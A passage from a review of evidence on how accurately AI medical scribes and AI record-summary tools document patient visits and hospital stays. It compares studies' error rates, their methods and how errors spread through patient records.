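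Anderson and colleagues used lists of key elements that two clinical experts drew up for each visit. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) instead asked doctors whether the draft left out anything they would have included themselves. By that standard, a doctor who writes brief notes will report fewer omissions in the same draft than one who writes thorough notes.

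### Tests on simulated visits

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro and colleagues (2025) turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, in specialties from cardiology to paediatrics, into edited scripts. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud to an AI scribe. The study tested two unnamed commercial scribes, and two residents each read all 11 scripts with both products, which gave 44 draft notes. The residents then looked for errors in the drafts, and two researchers sorted the errors into types.

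In a test of two AI products, 31 of 44 draft notes (70%) contained errors. There were 127 errors in all, an average of 2.9 per draft. The two products made almost the same number of errors, but omissions accounted for 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The second product more often included irrelevant or misplaced text. In one omission, the draft recorded an ear examination without specifying which ear. The researchers first submitted their paper in August 2024, so the products were probably no newer than that summer. The test may have been easier than a real clinic, because the speakers read from tidied scripts in a controlled setting.

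Between December 2024 and February 2025, Anderson and colleagues tested four commercial AI scribes and one free one on 14 simulated visits. On average, 26.3% of the key elements were missing from the note or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. For the free product, 46.1% of elements were missing or wrong, compared with an average of about 21% for the four commercial products. The free product also wrote much shorter notes.

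Notes in this test averaged 16.4 errors, more than five times as many as in the test by Biro and colleagues. Together with the 26.3% rate, that implies about 60 key elements per visit, all of which the graders checked. The residents in the earlier test had no list of key elements and reported only the errors they noticed, which probably explains much of the difference.

Speech recognition seems to have caused only a small share of the errors in the notes, and most probably arose when the language model wrote the note. The commercial products' transcripts had an average of 13.9 errors that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of these did, or roughly three per note.

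The five products also failed on different details. Only 35.8% of the elements were right in all five products' notes, and only 4.3% were missing or wrong in all five. A clinic that switches products might therefore replace one set of errors with another.

Two clinicians rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 4. Notes averaged 3.0 errors that could cause moderate to severe harm, or about 2.2 without the free product. Two products left out the aspirin allergy of a pregnant patient whose baby was moving less than usual. The free product made the only error that the clinicians rated as potentially fatal. The doctor planned to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start a named antibiotic, but according to the note, the doctor would consider admission and would start antibiotics only after confirming an infection.

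### Real visits, rated by the doctors who held them

Taylor and colleagues describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians, mostly in family and internal medicine, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts (4.7%). They reported omissions in 18% of the rated drafts, hallucinations in 11.5% and accidental inclusions in 9.3%. An accidental inclusion was something said in the visit that the scribe reported inaccurately or attributed to the wrong person. The physicians also reported possible bias in four drafts.

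The physician rated the risk each error would pose if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent harm). The table gives an example of each rating and the number of errors that received it.

| Rating | Example | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Added advice on substance abuse that the clinician did not give | Not counted |
| 1 | Missed an existing spine clinic appointment and recorded a referral still to be made | 49 |
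| 2 | Reported an electrocardiogram (an electrical trace of the heart) as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan) | 34 |
| 3 | Wrongly recorded that the patient was on methadone | 36 |
| 4 | Added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan | 16 |
| 5 | Wrongly recorded that the patient should continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug | 7 |

The paper reports that 94.7% of the drafts (337 of 356) had no significant errors, meaning errors rated 4 or 5. Only 68% received a perfect score, so the share of faulty drafts is 5.3% (19 drafts) if only significant errors count, or 32% if anything short of a perfect score does. If the rated drafts were typical, the pilot would have produced about 400 drafts with a significant error in two months.

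In the results, a rating of 0 means "no concerns", but the examples of that rating include invented advice, so the published hallucination rate probably leaves out some invented details that the physician thought harmless.

The ratings also depended on each physician's judgement and memory. Physicians typically assessed the draft about four hours after the visit and had no transcript to compare it with. They could have forgotten the same details that the scribe left out, in which case the true omission rate was higher than 18%. The participants were early adopters, who may be more forgiving of a tool they chose to try.

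The scribe's vendor supplied data on how much the physicians edited 960 of the drafts. The median change was 9.0% of the words, and the physicians left 143 drafts (14.9%) unedited. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

These editing figures are a poor measure of accuracy. The ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 drafts with editing data, presumably to adjust the style or level of detail. A physician may also leave a draft unedited either because it is accurate or because they didn't read it closely.

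Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, collected similar ratings at a medical group in Hawaii that tried the scribe Abridge from December 2024 to February 2025. Clinicians rated 494 of their own notes from 1 to 5. They gave 86.6% of the notes a 4 or 5 for accuracy and 82.5% a 4 or 5 for thoroughness, and left 21.1% unedited.

Those results sound better than the ones from Davis, but the difference may come from the questions asked. Only 40.5% of the Hawaii notes got the top mark for accuracy. A 4 might mean that the note contained a small error, or that the clinician never gives top marks. The survey doesn't separate these cases, so its results can't be converted into an error rate.

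### The Ontario procurement test

The widest test of commercial products came from Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, when it was selecting scribe vendors for healthcare providers to buy from. It gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals evaluated the notes the vendors sent back. The agency approved 20 vendors.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), published in May, reviewed the evaluators' comments on the approved vendors. All 20 had produced inaccurate notes:

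- Nine products fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or a finding of "no masses" that nobody on the recording had mentioned.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six of these did so in both.

These are counts of products, not notes. If each vendor submitted one note per recording, 23 of the 40 notes missed mental health details, and between 12 and 24 named the wrong drug. Two recordings are also a very small sample. Since every vendor received the same two, a single hard-to-hear drug name could account for the errors in most of the 12 products.

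Accuracy had little influence on which vendors won approval. It was worth 4% of the available points (20 of 530), while a business presence in Ontario was worth 30%. The approved vendors averaged 12 of the 20 points for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points overall but had no minimum score to meet on any one criterion, so a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls and still passed with up to 437 points.

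In Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian healthcare, objected to the audit. He said everyone in the industry already knew that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that newer products are better. He added that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

Falk is right that the test can't show how often current products make errors. But the age of the tested products doesn't affect the audit's main criticism, which is that the agency saw these errors and approved the products under a scoring system that gave accuracy very little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario also found that doctors had guidance to check the notes but did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so.

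The test may have overstated the products' accuracy. The vendors took the recordings away, generated the notes offline and submitted them with a signed statement that they had not edited them. According to the audit, a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the result. The audit presents no evidence that any vendor did, but submitting the best of several attempts would have hidden some of a product's usual errors.

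The audit recommended learning from other countries and cited England, where health service organisations were told in April 2025 guidance to use only scribes registered as low-risk medical devices. That example is out of date. Fox and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's medicines regulator published guidance under which a scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. A month later, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, had found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. Scribes made the same kinds of error in the Ontario test, but the Healthwatch finding doesn't show how common such errors are now.

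### Three commercial products in summer 2026

The most recent large audit is *One note in three*, in which Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes, most of them generated in August 2026 and the rest in June. They did the work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in showing that scribes need evaluation, though not in favouring any of the three products. They have published their prompts and all their findings, with evidence from the transcripts.

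AI models did nearly all the searching and checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, flagged 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, but many were repeats, leaving roughly 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one upheld finding.

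The largest group of findings (111) concerned allergies and medicines. In a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer to a question about allergies, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note replaced the ibuprofen that a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

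Another 93 findings were invented names or sexes, and 44 were invented calendar dates. The products in this test could not read the patient's record, so some of these errors might not occur in a clinic where the scribe can. Without these two groups, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Other notes recorded plans as things that had already happened. One recorded an electrocardiogram as performed by the clinic that day, although the patient still had to book it. Another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The next doctor could wrongly assume that the test had been done or that the patient was taking both drugs.

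Clinicians checked a small sample of the models' work. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 findings, and an outside clinician agreed with all 12 she saw. But they also saw 13 candidate errors that the models had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. Either the models were stricter than clinicians, in which case 31.3% is too low by clinical standards, or people given a list of suspected errors tend to agree with it. The clinicians rejected only one suspected error in 46 judgements, so this sample is not enough to tell which.

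The rate also varied with the type of consultation. It was 43.4% for recorded UK primary care consultations, 28.3% for US outpatient visits, and below 20% for scenarios the researchers wrote themselves, so a different mix would have changed the overall rate. All the consultations were in English, so the study doesn't cover problems such as the interpreter errors that Rabotin and colleagues found scribes copying into notes.

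### Why the published rates disagree

| Study | Date of the notes | Who looked for errors | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Mid-2024 or earlier | Residents who had just read the script aloud | Error in 70% of drafts |
| Taylor and colleagues | July to August 2024 | The treating physician, from memory | Concern in 32% of drafts, significant error in 5.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | December 2024 to February 2025 | Graders with a list of key elements | 26.3% of elements missing or wrong |
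| Fox and colleagues | June and August 2026 | AI models with the transcript | Error in 31.3% of notes |

Some of the disagreement comes from reporting rates in different units. Asgari and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences were unsupported, which looks far better than anything in the table partly because it is a rate per sentence. If those 191 sentences were spread at random across the 450 notes, about 35% of the notes would have contained at least one.

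The reviewer's standard matters even more. Claude Opus 5 confirmed an error in 28% of notes under Fox and colleagues' strict instruction and in 97% under their lenient one. The choice of model mattered too, since GPT-5.5 confirmed errors in 55% of the same notes under the strict instruction.

The notes were the same in each of these reviews, so the gap between 31% and 70% in the table could exist even if the products did not differ. These studies therefore can't reliably show whether scribes improved between 2024 and 2026.

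The products do differ, though. Biro and colleagues tested two scribes with the same procedure and found very different shares of omissions. In the 2026 audit, the rates for the three products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% of notes. Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because one product received written transcripts while the other two received audio.

#### Disagreement over omissions

Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits that used human reviewers, but only 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. They attribute the difference mainly to their method, in which AI models reviewed the suspected errors. The models confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript and finding nothing there, but has to argue that an omitted detail should have been in the note. A strict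 reviewer can nearly always find a reason to leave it out.

The audits also differ on where in the note a detail has to appear. Fox and colleagues reviewed 40 suspected omissions that their models had rejected, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some other methods count a fact as missing if it isn't in the right section. That seems closer to how clinicians use notes, since a doctor who looks for allergies under "Allergies" may miss one mentioned in the history.

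Two of the studies found omissions in a similar share of notes. Taylor and colleagues found them in 18% of drafts, and Fox and colleagues in 15.4% of notes. The similarity might be a coincidence, because one study relied on doctors' memories and the other on AI models with transcripts.

#### Reviewers without a transcript

People who review notes without automated help probably miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's 2026 preprint that compared AI notes with clinicians' notes on 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians reviewing the same notes without its help found errors in 6.2%. Some of the extra errors may be false alarms or trivial, but the result is still a reason to treat the doctors' ratings from Davis and Hawaii as underestimates of the number of errors. Those doctors are still better placed than an outsider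 to judge which errors mattered.

A note can score well for overall quality and still contain errors or omit something important, such as the patient's allergy. The notes in the test by Anderson and colleagues scored an average of 36 out of 45 on the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), a scale for rating qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. Yet about a quarter of the key elements were missing or wrong. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) likewise rated the notes from six scribes in Canadian primary care as good to excellent, but found persistent omissions.

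### How do they compare with notes that people write?

In the largest direct comparison, clinicians wrote better notes than AI scribes. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for former US service members, recorded five simulated primary care visits. They had 11 AI scribes and a group of clinicians write notes from the recordings. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that 18 clinicians took part, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, and that 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

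The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five visits. According to Federal Practitioner, each visit had three human notes, and six raters scored each note out of 50 on a ten-quality version of the PDQI-9. For a patient with acute low back pain, the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3. The AI notes did worse on every quality, with especially large gaps in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. The gaps were wider in the visits with background noise or face masks.

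The test was fair in one important respect, because the clinicians worked from the same difficult recordings as the software. But the scale is not very reliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). Using six raters per note reduces this problem, and a gap of 23.5 points is hard to attribute to noise, though smaller gaps deserve more caution.

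*For the record* describes the wider evidence as mixed, with AI notes often scoring well for organisation and thoroughness and reviewers often preferring them. In the veterans' study, by contrast, the human notes did better in every visit, so difficult audio can't fully explain the result. The choice of products might explain it, but the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting the results for individual vendors.

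Fox and colleagues also cite a vendor's 2025 study that compared notes by its own AI scribe with physicians' notes for the same visits. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of the physicians'. The physicians' rate suggests that an AI error rate is hard to interpret without a human rate measured the same way. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit has no human notes for comparison.

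#### Everyday human notes

Clinicians who know that raters will score their notes may write better ones than they would at the end of a full clinic. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) studied notes written in conditions closer to ordinary practice. They filmed 49 real visits, all without scribes, with 11 clinicians at veterans' clinics in the American Midwest, and compared the transcripts with the clinicians' notes.

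Only 15 of the 49 notes fully covered the medical issues that patients had raised, and only 22 fully covered the psychological and social ones. Nearly half contained information that the researchers expected to find in the transcript but could not. Weiner and colleagues suspect that templates contributed, since a template can fill a note with standard examination findings that the clinician never checks. Some of the unverified content may have been true, for example if a clinician examined a patient without describing the result aloud. The notes still averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy on the PDQI-9, which is further evidence that notes with errors can score well on that scale.

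An earlier study, which Weiner and colleagues summarise, avoided the effect of being watched by having actors visit 36 physicians unannounced and secretly record 105 consultations. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and included 181 false ones, or about 4.3 omissions and 1.7 false findings per visit. By comparison, Biro and colleagues counted about two omissions and fewer than 0.5 false or added statements per AI draft.

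The two studies used different visits and different ways of finding errors, so they do not show that the AI drafts were better. But the figures for human-written notes undermine the assumption that AI scribes are replacing accurate notes. Overall, the evidence suggests that the AI scribes in these tests were less accurate than a careful clinician. It does not show whether they were less accurate than a clinician in a hurry.

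None of these comparisons covers the final note that the clinician signs. Taylor Anderson, who led the study of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner in 2026 that no research had examined the edited version that goes into the patient's record. Careful correction could make that note better than what either the software or the clinician would produce alone, but a clinician who signs the draft unread leaves all its errors in the record.

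## How faithfully do AI systems summarise an existing patient record?

In most studies where physicians looked for errors, AI summaries of patient records left out important information more often than they invented it. The two main measurements from live use both come from Stanford, but their methods of counting errors differ too much to combine the results into one rate.

An AI scribe works from one conversation, which the clinician has just had. A record summary draws on years of notes, test results and medication lists that many people wrote, often without reading each other's entries. Those entries repeat and contradict one another, and clinicians copy text from one note into the next, so an old statement can reappear under a recent date. The system therefore has to decide which entries still apply as well as restate them accurately. The reader usually can't check the summary from memory,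 and checking it fully means reading the record.

### What hospitals use these systems for

The most studied use is the discharge summary, which tells a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, consider writing one much more complex than drafting a note of an outpatient visit, because the system has to condense all the notes from a stay. AI systems also summarise a patient's chart before an appointment, answer questions about the record, and draft replies to patients' messages. If a clinician misses an error in a drafted reply, the error goes directly to the patient.

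Some of these tools come with the hospital's record software. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) reports that clinicians use the chart summaries in the Epic record system more than 16 million times a month. Idem Labs argues for outside evaluation of such tools, so it has a reason to emphasise how widely they are used. Even a much lower number would far exceed the few hundred summaries in the published evaluations.

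### Discharge summaries by physicians and by GPT-4

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, made the most careful comparison with human work. They had GPT-4 Turbo write the narrative part of the discharge summary from the notes for each of 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. Physicians then reviewed the AI summary and the original physician's summary without knowing which was which. Two hospital physicians separately checked each pair for errors against all the notes from the stay. The study used past records, so no AI summary reached a patient's chart.

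| Average per summary | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The AI summaries had 60% more errors than the physicians' summaries, and omissions accounted for about four-fifths of the difference. Both had similar numbers of hallucinations. Some of the physicians' hallucinations may have been true, because a doctor writing a discharge summary can include things nobody had yet put in the notes.

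The average error was about equally harmful in both groups (1.35 for AI and 1.34 for physicians), so the AI summaries probably scored worse for overall harm because they had more errors. Six AI errors and five physician errors could have caused permanent harm. Ten of these 11 were omissions.

Reviewers still rated the two groups about equally for overall quality and had no clear preference between them. They found the AI summaries more concise and coherent but less comprehensive.

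The test was easier than much hospital work because it excluded long stays, patients who moved between specialties, and stays with more than about 23,000 words of notes. However, the model is old by late 2026, and newer ones may omit less.

### Live use at Stanford

#### Discharge drafts

Stanford researchers built a tool called MedAgentBrief and tried it in a 24-bed hospital unit from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Every night, it used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's stay from the admission note and daily progress notes. The unit's 11 physicians received the drafts by email and could use or ignore them. They used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges (57%).

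Physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They considered 88 of the drafts harmless even if left unedited, and one likely to cause moderate harm. The other 11 presumably had the potential for mild harm, since the physicians reported no potential for severe harm.

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes the one case rated moderate. The draft correctly reported that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. But it left out that the patient had already completed a nine-day course, and that the oral antibiotics were to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume that they were continuing the original treatment. Independent reviewers later disagreed with the moderate rating, judging that the draft posed no risk.

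These rates probably make the drafts look better than they were. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't use, and they may have ignored some drafts because of poor quality. They were also treating patients at the time, while the San Francisco reviewers were specifically assigned to find errors.

The drafts sometimes helped physicians notice things they might have left out. April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the study, said one draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the hospital stay but the patient's regular doctors needed to know about.

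#### ChatEHR

Stanford's larger system, ChatEHR, lets clinicians request summaries and ask questions from inside the patient's record. It can load a patient's whole history, including records from other hospitals. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes its first three months of general use, from September to December 2025. ChatEHR had more than 3,400 active users by July 2026, according to Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*.

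The researchers checked the 719 summaries in a 10% sample of conversations against the patients' records. They found an average of 0.73 hallucinations (statements without support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (statements that the record contradicted) per summary. Half of the summaries had no more than one such error. The averages were similar in a July 2025 pilot, at 0.74 hallucinations and 1.75 inaccuracies.

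The study did not count omissions. The checking software also had instructions to grade potential harm from 1 to 5, but the paper gives no harm results.

Reported hallucinations were far more common for ChatEHR than for MedAgentBrief, where physicians found them in only two of 100 drafts. Part of the difference may be real, because a history covering many years is harder to summarise than one hospital stay. But the two systems were also checked differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro checked ChatEHR's summaries, using an adapted version of the VeriFact method that compared each piece of a summary with up to 200 short passages from the record, or roughly 16,000 words. If the supporting sentence was outside those passages, a true statement would count as a hallucination. Busy physicians may also have missed inventions in MedAgentBrief's drafts that the software would have caught. The ChatEHR paper reports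 no test of how often clinicians agreed with this version of the checker, so the size of either effect is unknown.

User feedback can't establish how faithful the summaries are. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied what appears to be the same system and found that users had rated only 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). Residents used it often but seldom left ratings. Users may also give a thumbs-down to a correct answer because they dislike its style, or a thumbs-up to an answer with an error they didn't notice.

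#### Questions asked of the record

The error counts for ChatEHR cover only its summaries, which made up 31% of requests. Questions, such as whether a patient has had recent chemotherapy, made up 42%, and nobody has published a comparable error rate for the answers. An incorrect "no" gives the reader no passage to check, as when a system misses a contract clause.

In a smaller study, *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4.1 to a hospital database in Tokyo and gave it six tasks from the hospital's infection control team. The model consistently chose the right search tools, which shows that the connection works. However, the study used past records from only eight patients, so it can't establish an error rate for routine use.

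### Summaries built into commercial record systems

Stanford switched off MedAgentBrief in April 2026 because its record vendor was about to introduce a similar tool. According to TechTarget, the researchers had warned in their paper that vendors were adding language models to record systems while "often prioritizing speed over validation". Three studies have tested summary tools built into commercial record systems, but none tested them in routine care.

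#### Chart summaries in San Diego

In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), Kahl, Frieden and colleagues asked ten physicians to try Epic's chart summaries on recent patient records in August and September 2024. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. Forty-six comments were about missing information, 20 about confusing information and five about hallucinated or wrong information. The researchers did not ask the physicians to rate harm.

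In one case, a note listed tests for a possible kidney transplant, but the summary left them out. In another, according to the physician's comment, a cardiologist had described a narrowed heart valve as severe, but the summary called it moderate. That difference could affect how soon the patient needs treatment.

The version they tested used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only about 6,000 words, including its own answer. Physicians commented 27 times on this limit, which in one case restricted the summary to two notes. Newer models can process far more text, so the limit should now cause fewer omissions. But a higher limit would not fix the transplant example, since the tool had processed the relevant note and still left the information out.

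#### Discharge summaries in Groningen

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) evaluated Epic's discharge tool, which ran on GPT-4o, at a Dutch university hospital. The researchers collected 292 physician-written summaries from one week in April 2025 and generated an AI version of each. Two clinicians rated every pair without knowing who or what had written them.

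The AI summaries scored lower than the comparison summaries for completeness, with a median of 4.5 out of 5 compared with 5.0, and about the same for correctness. They were also much shorter, averaging 124 words compared with 204. Twenty of the AI summaries (6.8%) scored 2 or less for completeness. Of these, ten lacked the course of the illness, nine lacked the plan for further care and five lacked details of medication.

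The raters reported no hallucinations, but they judged both hallucinations and correctness without seeing the full record. They could notice an implausible statement or a conflict between the two summaries, but they would probably miss an invented detail that sounded plausible.

The raters judged whether they would trust each summary for routine use, which is the closest measure of harm because nobody rated harm directly. Both raters trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones, and both rejected nine AI summaries (3.1%) and none of the physicians'. The hospital has since put the tool into routine use and requires clinicians to review and edit its drafts, a step the study did not test.

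#### Edited summaries in New York

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) simulated the editing step at NYU Langone in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*. They used records from 100 hospital stays in December 2023 and an AI tool from the hospital's record vendor, apparently Epic. Resident physicians had ten minutes to read each record and three minutes to edit a summary, without knowing whether a physician or the AI had written it. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions.

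The edited AI summaries were more complete than the edited physician summaries but contained more invented statements. The finding on completeness conflicts with the results from San Francisco and Groningen. The residents may have filled in some of the AI's omissions, or this tool may have written fuller summaries. The study gives comparative ratings, not error counts, and does not rate harm.

### A drug that someone stopped in March

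In January, a patient's medication list includes spironolactone, a heart drug that can raise potassium. On 12 March, a cardiologist stops it because the patient's potassium is too high and records this in a note, but nobody updates the list. In June, an AI system writes in a summary that the patient "currently takes spironolactone 25 mg daily". A doctor who relies on the summary might renew the prescription.

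Whether the summary is unfaithful depends on what the system received.

| Source the system received | Label for "currently takes spironolactone" |
|---|---|
| Only an undated list headed "current medications" | Supported, but by a stale entry |
| Only a list dated January | Unsupported, because the list doesn't cover June |
| The list and the March note | Contradicted, unless a later entry restarts the drug |

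A system given only the undated list cannot determine that the patient has stopped taking the drug. The fault lies in the record, or with whoever chose what to load. ChatEHR users select the types of data and the period they want, and only a third of sessions include every type of data. A user who loads medication orders but not notes could get a summary that matches all the loaded data and is still wrong about the patient's treatment.

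If the system has the March note, its mistake is relying on the wrong entry. Choosing the most recent entry won't always fix this. Suppose a skin specialist writes a note in May and copies in the January medication list. The latest entry now includes spironolactone, but only the March note records a decision about it. The system has to distinguish a doctor's decision from a copied list, as a lawyer has to distinguish an amendment from the clause it replaced.

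Automated checking may not resolve this either. Shah and colleagues instructed their checker to count a fact as supported if the source explicitly states it and unsupported if the source contradicts it. Here the record both states the fact and contradicts it, so instructions for this kind of check need an explicit rule for conflicting entries.

The patient may also have misunderstood the cardiologist and still be taking the tablets. The summary would then be correct about what the patient takes, but someone would have to ask the patient to find out.

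The most useful summary would report the conflict, for example "spironolactone stopped on 12 March for high potassium; still on the January list". *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a November 2026 review, similarly recommends that summaries identify their source documents and dates and separate documented facts from the system's interpretation. Even if the system chose the wrong entry, a date such as "on the January list" would give the doctor a reason to check.

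None of the hospital studies above gives a separate rate for outdated medication entries, but several found related errors. Shah and colleagues reviewed ChatEHR's errors by hand and found that mistakes in the order of events were among the main problems. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) lists confusion over dates and the status of tasks among its three main types of error. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a GPT summary gave the plan from a shift handover, to wait for test results and psychiatric advice, as the final plan, although the doctors had since decided that the patient was safe to go home.

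A summary can also name the right drug but give a made-up reason for changing the dose. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, an AI summary attributed an increase in a patient's metformin to worsening diabetes. In the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done. A doctor relying on the summary might wrongly conclude that the treatment was failing.

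### How an error becomes a source

Once a clinician signs a summary, it becomes part of the record that the next summary draws on. If a doctor signs the June summary, spironolactone appears as a current drug in a signed document that is newer than the March note. A discharge summary in August may repeat the error. The January list, the copied list in May, and the June and August summaries would then all contradict the single March note, and a system that gives more weight to recent or frequent statements would be more likely to get the drug wrong. Correcting the medication list would leave the error in the other copies.

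Omissions can spread too. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* (Smith and Judeh, 2026) gives an invented example of a woman who has a blood clot in her lung after a long flight and takes oral contraceptives, which raise the risk of clots. An AI-generated emergency note reads only "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation." Both statements are true, but a later doctor who sees only that note might not realise that her contraception needs review. The missing details may still be elsewhere in the chart, but the note gives no reason to look for them.

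Smith, who works for a clinical documentation company, and Judeh acknowledge that copying and pasting spread errors long before generative AI. They expect AI to make errors spread faster and less visibly, but write that the size of the clinical risk from errors reaching later models "remains uncertain".

The available measurements cover only parts of the process. The New York experiment suggests that some fabrications would remain after editing and enter the signed record. Subramanian and Rosner caution that the residents were reading about unfamiliar patients under time pressure, which may have made subtle errors harder to catch. A physician who had treated the patient might catch more of them.

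*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested what happens when a second model summarises text that AI has already padded or made to sound too certain about a diagnosis. In the results for Google's Gemma 4, the overall quality of the second summary hardly differed from that of a control that used neutrally reworded text, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring about general quality, but an overall score can easily miss a single error carried over from the earlier text.

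## How do clinicians check AI drafts, and what do they miss?

Most clinicians check an AI draft by reading it and correcting whatever looks wrong. In a 2025 simulation, 20 physicians checked AI-drafted replies to patients this way and, on average, missed the error in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Data from live use of AI scribes show how much text clinicians change, but not how many errors they miss.

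### What a review involves

An AI scribe takes about a minute to draft the note for a 15-minute visit. The clinician then reads, edits and signs it. Some products link the draft to the transcript, so a clinician who doubts a sentence can look up what the patient said. Clinicians need different information to check different statements properly.

| Statement in the draft | What the clinician can check it against |
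|---|---|
| The clinician examined the patient's abdomen | Memory, if the visit was recent |
| The plan is a blood test and a review in two weeks | Memory, and any orders already placed |
| The pain began ten days ago | The recording |
| The patient denies black stools | The recording, or the patient |
| The dizziness was the patient's, not her husband's | The recording, because the transcript may name the wrong speaker |
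| The patient takes 10 mg of a long-standing drug | The medical record, or the patient |

The transcript is a weaker check than the recording. If the software misheard "fifteen" as "fifty", the error will be in both the transcript and the note. But the recording may soon be deleted. The scribe in the Hawaii pilot by Harvey and colleagues kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days, and the one in the Amsterdam hospital deleted the audio after a week. *For the record* prefers automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy but limits how long anyone can check a disputed sentence.

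Omissions are harder to notice than additions. A clinician who reads an invented sentence can check it against memory, but has to recall a missing detail without a prompt, while reading a fluent account that seems complete. Suppose a doctor asks about 12 symptoms, the patient says no to all of them, and the draft records only nine of those answers. The doctor may remember one of the missing answers and add it without realising that two more are missing.

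### A simulation with faulty drafts

Biro and colleagues ran the 2025 simulation with primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, each physician reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients, and four of the drafts contained a significant error:

- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
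- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

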